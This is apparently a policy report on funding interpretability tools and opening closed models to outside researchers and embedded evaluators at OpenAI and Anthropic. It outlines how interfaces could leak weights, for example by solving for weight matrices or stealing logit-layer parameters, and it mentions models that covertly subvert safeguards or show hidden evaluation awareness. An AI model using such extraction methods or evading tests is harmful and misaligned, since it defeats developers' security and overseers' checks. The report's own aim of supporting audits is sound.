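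In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of checking the most successful neighbour's strategy and copying all of it if it is better. Otherwise, the researcher either tries changing one choice independently or asks the AI. The basic AI advises everyone to copy the computational choices of the most successful researcher in the community. Researchers accept only changes that improve their own results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

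Uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on how separate the two halves of the problem were. When at least eight of the ten choices that affect a result (counting the choice itself) lay in the same half, light or moderate use of the AI improved the final results. When seven or fewer did, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. A computational method that worked for the leading researcher often did not suit the rest of another researcher's strategy.

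Communities with narrow skills, whose members could each change only five choices, kept a small benefit. Those whose members could each change fifteen also improved quickly at first, but often ended up worse off than without the AI. They had more good strategies to discover but stopped looking too soon.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, the AI copied a random researcher from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader. This helped when the two halves were nearly separate but not when they were closely linked. In the second, the AI recommended the single computational change that would most improve each researcher's strategy. This helped in a much wider range of conditions, and it helped more when researchers spent their own time on the choices the AI could not advise on.

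The second remedy is hard to achieve in practice because the simulated AI knows each strategy perfectly and predicts the effect of every change. The researchers also know immediately whether a change has helped, whereas someone who adopts a bad method in real life may not find out for years.

The simulation is not about interpretability toolchains, but researchers who rely on the same default settings and tutorial notebooks also get the same advice. If the comparison holds, a funder should encourage uniformity in choices that have little to do with the research question and diversity in choices that matter a lot to it. For example, which computer holds the weights rarely affects what a study finds, but the design and training text of a feature dictionary can determine which concepts the study finds.

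### The case for concentration

The first argument is scale. Groups that share one hosted copy of a very large model need far fewer processors than groups that each load their own. This supports shared hosting but not a single library, because copying a library costs almost nothing. In practice, hosting and library choice are linked, since NDIF runs experiments written for NNsight. A funder could pay for a host that also accepts experiments from a second library.

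Common standards also help different people work together. Bau, who leads NDIF and so has an interest in the answer, argues that a uniform way of interacting with models would encourage a more diverse set of developers, because they could build on each other's tools. The argument has support from outside his project. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, were sceptical of most arguments for the spread of transformers through machine learning, but accepted that sharing one kind of model let language and vision researchers read each other's papers and borrow techniques. Historians of science call this kind of sharing a "trading zone", where people can cooperate without agreeing on everything.

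Fishman and Hancox-Li object that a standard can survive because people have invested in it, even if something else would be better. Once a field has built its software and skills around one approach, a rival looks worse partly because it has received less work. Their example is from image recognition, where transformers had overtaken an older design. When researchers gave the older design some of the same engineering improvements, it became competitive again on large image collections. A field can reduce this risk by standardising the format in which tools exchange data and leaving people free to write different tools.

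The third argument is that results accumulate only if people can compare them. The circuit studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed were hard to compare because each used its own test. A shared test would fix that, but its flaws would affect every study, as when AxBench adopted incorrect feature labels from Neuronpedia. A sensible compromise is for every study to report one common score, with each group free to add its own test.

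### The case for competition

Two toolchains with independent errors can expose each other's mistakes. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that agreement between different methods strengthens a conclusion even when nobody knows which method to trust. They add that the alternatives must be viable: flexible enough for the questions people ask, fast enough to use, and accurate enough to give meaningful answers.

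Money spent on a second library could instead pay for testing the first. If testing halved the first library's error rate from 20% to 10%, it would do more good than adding a second library that also has a 20% error rate and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, since both would be wrong in 12% of cases. It would do less good than adding one with independent errors, since both would then be wrong in only 4% of cases. A funder should therefore check what code and assumptions a proposed library shares with existing ones before considering how many features it has.

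Different tools also lead people to different questions and answers. If everyone had used transcoders, for example, they might have missed the helix that earlier methods found in how models handle numbers. But an unusual question alone doesn't require a rival toolchain. Adding the missing code to a popular library lets far more people study the question. A separate toolchain is easier to justify when the popular one's basic design makes the question impossible to study.

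Finally, a single toolchain is a single point of failure. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare shared models with open-source software, where many users can look for faults but any fault they miss affects all of them. Their example is the security flaw in log4j, a widely used logging tool. In interpretability, losing a maintainer or a grant could do similar damage, especially to NDIF and NNsight, which depend on the same award.

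Backup providers can reduce part of this risk without competing toolchains. The eDIF pilot ran on NDIF's public code, and Bau's long-term plan is for several providers to offer the same interface. If one closed, users could move to another. But a bug in NNsight would still affect every provider, and only a library with different code would protect against that.

### Which assumptions fit interpretability

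These models describe simplified communities, and some of their assumptions suit interpretability much better than others.

| Assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Everyone can recognise a correct answer (Kitcher) | Poorly, except where researchers built the mechanism themselves |
| More users mean less credit for each (Kitcher) | Partly: groups race for the same result, but popular tools also attract readers |
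| Popularity makes a tool more attractive (De Langhe and Greiff) | Well, for libraries and ready-made dictionaries |
| People learn about an option only by using it (Zollman) | Poorly, since groups can test two methods on the same model |
| Researchers see at once whether a change helped (Fazelpour and colleagues) | Well for speed and bugs, poorly for explanations |

The first assumption matters most. The chemists will know when they have found the molecule's structure, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether a readable feature, a faithful circuit or success at a practical task counts as understanding a model.

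A second toolchain can also add false results, which reduces its value. Suppose a failed toolchain still produces a convincing but false result 30% of the time. With all ten groups on A, the expected number of false results is 0.12. With six on A and four on B, it is 0.31. The chance of a true success still rises from 0.60 to 0.74, but the field now has more than twice as many false results to identify and reject. A funder who pays for competing toolchains but not for a way to judge between them may leave the field more confused.

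The best way to judge competing toolchains is to test them on problems with known answers, such as circuits planted in a model. The toolchain that scores highest may still do badly on a frontier model, where nobody knows the mechanism, but one that can't find a planted circuit is unlikely to deserve more funding.

Disagreement about what counts as success can also be useful. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio simulated communities whose members judge results by different standards. These communities gained a great deal when scientists shared every approach they had explored, including those they considered worthless. A dictionary that fails to detect harmful prompts might still help someone looking for unexpected features. Funders could therefore require groups to publish the methods they gave up on, with enough detail for others to try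 them.

### What to fund at each layer

The right number of suppliers differs between layers of the toolchain. The suggestions below are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has tested different funding patterns in interpretability.

| Layer | What to support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | One shared service for each very large model, with a working backup elsewhere | Hardware is expensive and rarely affects the finding |
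| Intervention library | Two that run the model through different code | A check for hidden software faults |
| Feature dictionaries | At least two designs, with several random seeds, for the most-studied models | Design and chance both affect which features appear |
| Benchmarks | Several, including some with planted answers | Success is disputed |
| Viewers | Any number, using one open format | Switching is cheap if the data can move |

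The second library can be an existing one. TransformerLens's older rebuilt models already offer a fairly independent check, but they need better testing. Paying someone to repair the suspended acceptance tests and keep a handful of widely studied models working would probably cost much less than starting a third library, and researchers already know how to use TransformerLens.

If a new toolchain is worth building, the funder should pay the starting cost and support at least two groups that will use it. The grant should have an end date, since the benefit of diversity comes from testing an alternative, which doesn't require keeping it forever. Each time the two toolchains give conflicting results, their maintainers should find out why and record which one was wrong. If after three years every conflict has been traced to an error in the new toolchain, and researchers have not used it to answer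 any question they couldn't answer with the older one, the money would do more good elsewhere.

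## Opening closed models to more researchers

Funders can pay for software and processors, but only the developer of a closed model can let outsiders look inside it. The developer can do this in five main ways.

| Route | What outsiders can study | What could leak | Main cost | Who picks the researchers and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Everything inside the model | The whole model, permanently | Lost sales and control; hardware for researchers | Researchers themselves |
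| Host the internals behind an interface | Whatever values and edits the interface supports | Design details, and weights if it returns too much | Engineering and processors | The developer approves users, who choose questions within its menu |
| Run code that outsiders send in | Almost any analysis of the internals | Anything hidden in the results | Staff time to check code and results | Researchers propose, and the developer approves each job |
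| Release dictionaries or checkpoints | Features, or how a skill formed during training | Some design details from a dictionary; a whole model from a checkpoint | Training and storage | The developer picks what to release, and anyone can use it |
| Admit embedded assessors | Potentially the internals, training records and what staff know | Trade secrets that people remember | Vetting, equipment and staff time | Usually the developer, after negotiation |

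A dictionary is much less useful by itself than the other releases, because outsiders can't tell which features are active in a closed model without its activations. A developer could solve this by publishing the dictionary with an interface that returns feature strengths for any text. Checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, can be studied on their own, but each is a complete set of weights, so releasing a late one is about as risky as releasing the finished model.

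### Interfaces and outsiders' code

NDIF already lets people edit the activations of open models it hosts, and a developer could run a similar service for a closed model. For an 80-layer model and a 17-token sentence, patching each layer and token position separately takes 1,360 runs and returns 1,360 scores, which fit in a few kilobytes and reveal very little about the weights.

Returning raw activations is riskier. Much of a language model consists of steps of the form

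y = Wx

where x is a list of activations, W is a matrix of weights and y is the result. Someone who sees x and y for enough tokens can solve for W. If x has 8,192 numbers, 8,192 tokens are enough, provided that none of their activation lists is a combination of the others. That is only about 6,000 words of text, so limiting how much text a researcher may send offers little protection.

Even a model's final scores, called logits, reveal something about its internals, because the model computes them by multiplying its last activations by one more matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover that matrix from two small OpenAI models for under $20. The risk of such attacks is one plausible reason developers restrict access to token probabilities.

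Limiting how much data researchers can export works better. If a research team could export 100 megabytes a day, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take 22 years, or five and a half if the team first compressed each weight to four bits. Twenty teams working together could copy the compressed version in about 14 weeks, so the developer would also need to limit total exports across all teams.

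The same limit would rule out some legitimate research. The residual stream of a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up 1.3 megabytes per token, so a team could export it for only 76 tokens a day. Researchers would have to train feature dictionaries on the developer's machines.

Outside researchers can study a closed model without receiving a copy of its weights if the developer agrees to run their programs. They can write and debug their analysis on an open model, and the developer can then run it on the closed one and return the results. But the developer's staff have to check both the code and the output, because a program could hide copied weights in what looks like a table of results. If each check takes two days and a study needs thirty rounds of revision, the researchers will spend sixty working days waiting.

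Outside evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores protecting both sides with cryptography and secure hardware. With secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor can load the encrypted model and tests, run the tests on the model, and release only the results that both sides agreed to share. Both sides still have to trust the hardware and inspect the program that decides what to release. Methods that keep the data encrypted throughout the calculation need less trust in the hardware but are far too slow for routine work on a large model.

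### The case for white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more access to models. Testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

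White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients show which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. A tester can sometimes cause a failure by changing activations directly, before anyone has found an input that triggers it. Further training can show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is still able to carry it out. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, which would help them decide where to look.

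Access to a model's internals can help auditors, even though it doesn't make a poor tool work. Google DeepMind's researchers had all the access they needed and still found sparse autoencoders disappointing, but an auditor can use gradients and further training without understanding any of the model's features. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness has since provided a good example of something testers would miss if they could read only a model's text.

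Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to the timing of access. Outsiders have often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo points out that serious risks can arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Tests of a final version couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran on an internal prototype. Apollo would gain work from embedded evaluation, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

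In January 2026, researchers proposed three standard levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| 2 | Grey-box, meaning more than inputs and outputs but less than the full internals | Substantial |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Some outside evaluators have had no access to a model before its release, while others have had more than 20 business days. A longer period lets evaluators design their own tests, fix faults and run the tests again, but it takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

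Standard levels would make developers' promises easier to compare, but the levels suit interpretability less well because they tie access to the model to information about it. A group studying how a model adds numbers needs the model's activations and hardly any information about the company. A group studying how a bad habit developed may need the training records more than anything else. Bucknall and Trager's five categories of access separate these needs, so they are a better starting point for an interpretability agreement.

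### Theft, trade secrets and misuse

Giving more researchers access also gives thieves more accounts and laptops to attack. In 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models from the evaluator METR, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Both incidents seem minor, but they show that attackers target evaluators. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping all the work on its own equipment, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their embedded assessors.

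Trade secrets are harder to protect than model weights because they're small. An export limit might stop someone from copying 810 gigabytes of weights, but not from remembering one sentence about how a company prepares its training data. Developers therefore rely on contracts, screening and redaction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

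Redaction makes an assessment harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

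Access could also be misused, since a researcher who can steer a model away from recognising a test may also be able to steer it away from refusing dangerous requests. The developer could filter the model's answers, record every experiment and approve each user in advance. However, filters could block a study of how models detect harmful prompts, and detailed records would let the developer see a competitor's research ideas. For some studies, the interface could return only a score, such as a probe's estimate of whether a prompt is harmful, without producing dangerous text.

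### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years before it tried embedded assessment. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early versions of models since GPT-4. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers it had worked with. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations for GPT-5.

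In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16 the company announced a pilot with four organisations. Transluce, the only one not already mentioned in this report, is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| Assessor | Assignment | Announced access |
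|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
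| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their unfiltered reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are to check whether training encourages models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

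*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

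Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, including the winter holidays. OpenAI approves each person and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace.

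Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot includes at least one of those models. The unredacted findings, including those on internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access.

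METR's assignment gives its evaluators more choice. OpenAI chose the training run and set the terms of access, but METR decides what to look for and can change its searches and experiments as it goes. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of the company's monitoring systems.

Goodfire's role matters most for interpretability, since it is the only assessor whose announced task is to analyse the model's internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still produce good research, because debugging a frontier training run is a demanding test of interpretability methods, and few outsiders could arrange one. But helping OpenAI fix its models is not the same as independently checking the company, and OpenAI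 had explored buying Goodfire earlier in the year.

Critics compared the pilot with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find what they have overlooked.

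OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. The company deserves credit for giving capable critics access when no law required it, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. But the criticism of the promise is correct, because Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

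### The dispute over Apollo's access

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

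OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's account a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and not enough to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

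The disagreement is possible because OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage without saying how many. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the whole assessment, so OpenAI may have planned to widen the access later. If it doesn't, Nightingale is right about the consequences. Part of one model's training can provide evidence about what that training encourages, but it can't show whether models have misbehaved during internal use.

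### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use Anthropic's laptops and offices, and have roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. If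 those teams can read a model's activations, the METR team presumably can too.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms for publishing METR's findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms limit Anthropic more than those of METR's November assessment, which let the company redact anything non-public.

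Even a narrow exception that keeps architecture details confidential could affect interpretability more than other research. A sentence such as "head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" reveals something about how many layers and heads the model has. Researchers could give approximate positions, such as "about three-quarters of the way through the model", but another group couldn't repeat the experiment from that alone. An agreement could let a second group with access to the model receive the exact positions privately.

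Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence and authority, because bank examiners work for a government body with legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that critics see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. It adds that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. That removes the most direct conflict, but METR still depends on Anthropic for future access.

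Anthropic's published terms come closer than OpenAI's to employee-level access. Neither programme does much for a university group that wants to study a closed model's internals for its own reasons, because each company chose a few organisations and asked them mainly to do safety assessments.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic risks" under the Act.

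Developers who sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

After release, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of a model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They can do this through an interface, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. They should publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow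 rules such as not misusing personal data.

These protections would help interpretability researchers, but the code gives them no general right to see a model's internals. The list for evaluators after release doesn't include activations, and developers have considerable discretion over what access counts as adequate before release. The case for access also depends on the purpose of the research. A group looking for hidden evaluation awareness could argue that its work bears on a systemic risk, while a group studying how a model does arithmetic would have a much weaker case.

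### The argument over open weights

Publishing the weights avoids most of these negotiations. Researchers can choose their own questions, use any tools they like and check one another's results on exactly the same model. The developer can't withdraw access if it dislikes a finding, but it also can't shut the model down after an incident.

It also can't withdraw access from criminals. Anyone with enough hardware can train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, it is too late to recall it. Competitors can also study the design, which matters to a company that needs to earn back the cost of training.

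Much of the policy debate concerns *marginal risk*, the additional harm a release would cause compared with what people could already do using other models and the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that existing research was not good enough to measure this for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open weights for risks instead of restricting them immediately. Both judgements came before today's much more capable models, so they only weakly support releasing one now.

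The idea of marginal risk is still useful here. Releasing a closed model adds little danger if an open model such as Kimi K3 can already do nearly everything it can, but could add a great deal if the closed model is far better than any open model at breaking into computer systems. Supporters of American open models also point out that when American companies keep their weights private, researchers will turn to Chinese models. This supports releasing some competitive models, but not necessarily the most capable ones.

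Releasing a closed model's weights after a delay could help interpretability research, because many of the field's questions don't require the newest model. Apollo's tests found strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If Anthropic released that model's weights, many more groups could look for evaluation awareness that the model never writes down. Open models have improved since then, so the release would probably add less danger now than in 2025. Anthropic could reasonably object that attacks developed on the old model might also work on its successors. Before deciding, it could test this by letting a few outsiders develop attacks on the old model and trying them on the new one.

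### Terms that let outsiders choose their questions

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This is a good way to hold a company to its word, but the developer's claims then determine what evaluators investigate. A programme for independent interpretability research would need some places for questions that the developer didn't suggest, under terms like these:

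1. Applicants publish their questions before negotiations begin. The developer can reject a question only for reasons listed in advance, such as a specific security risk, and has to give its reason in writing.
2. A funder or scientific panel chooses the groups, using a lottery if too many qualify. The developer can screen people for security and conflicts of interest but can't choose among the qualified groups.
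3. The agreement names the models and checkpoints, the internal values that researchers can read or change, and the amount of computing they will get. Words such as "selected" and "adequate" need numbers beside them.
4. Researchers can use their own libraries and train their own dictionaries on the developer's machines. Otherwise a fault in the company's tools could affect every outside study.
5. The developer keeps the model available until the study ends and for a fixed period afterwards, so that a second group can repeat the main experiments. If it has to withdraw a dangerous model from ordinary use, it keeps a copy that approved researchers can run in isolation.
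6. Researchers can publish unfavourable results without the company's approval. Redactions fall into a short list of categories, the developer requests them within a fixed time, and the authors can explain how they affect the findings. An independent body sees the full version.
7. Someone outside the company settles disputes quickly, and any time that researchers lose while waiting is added to the end of the study. If four successive requests for access take two weeks each, a four-month project loses almost half its time.
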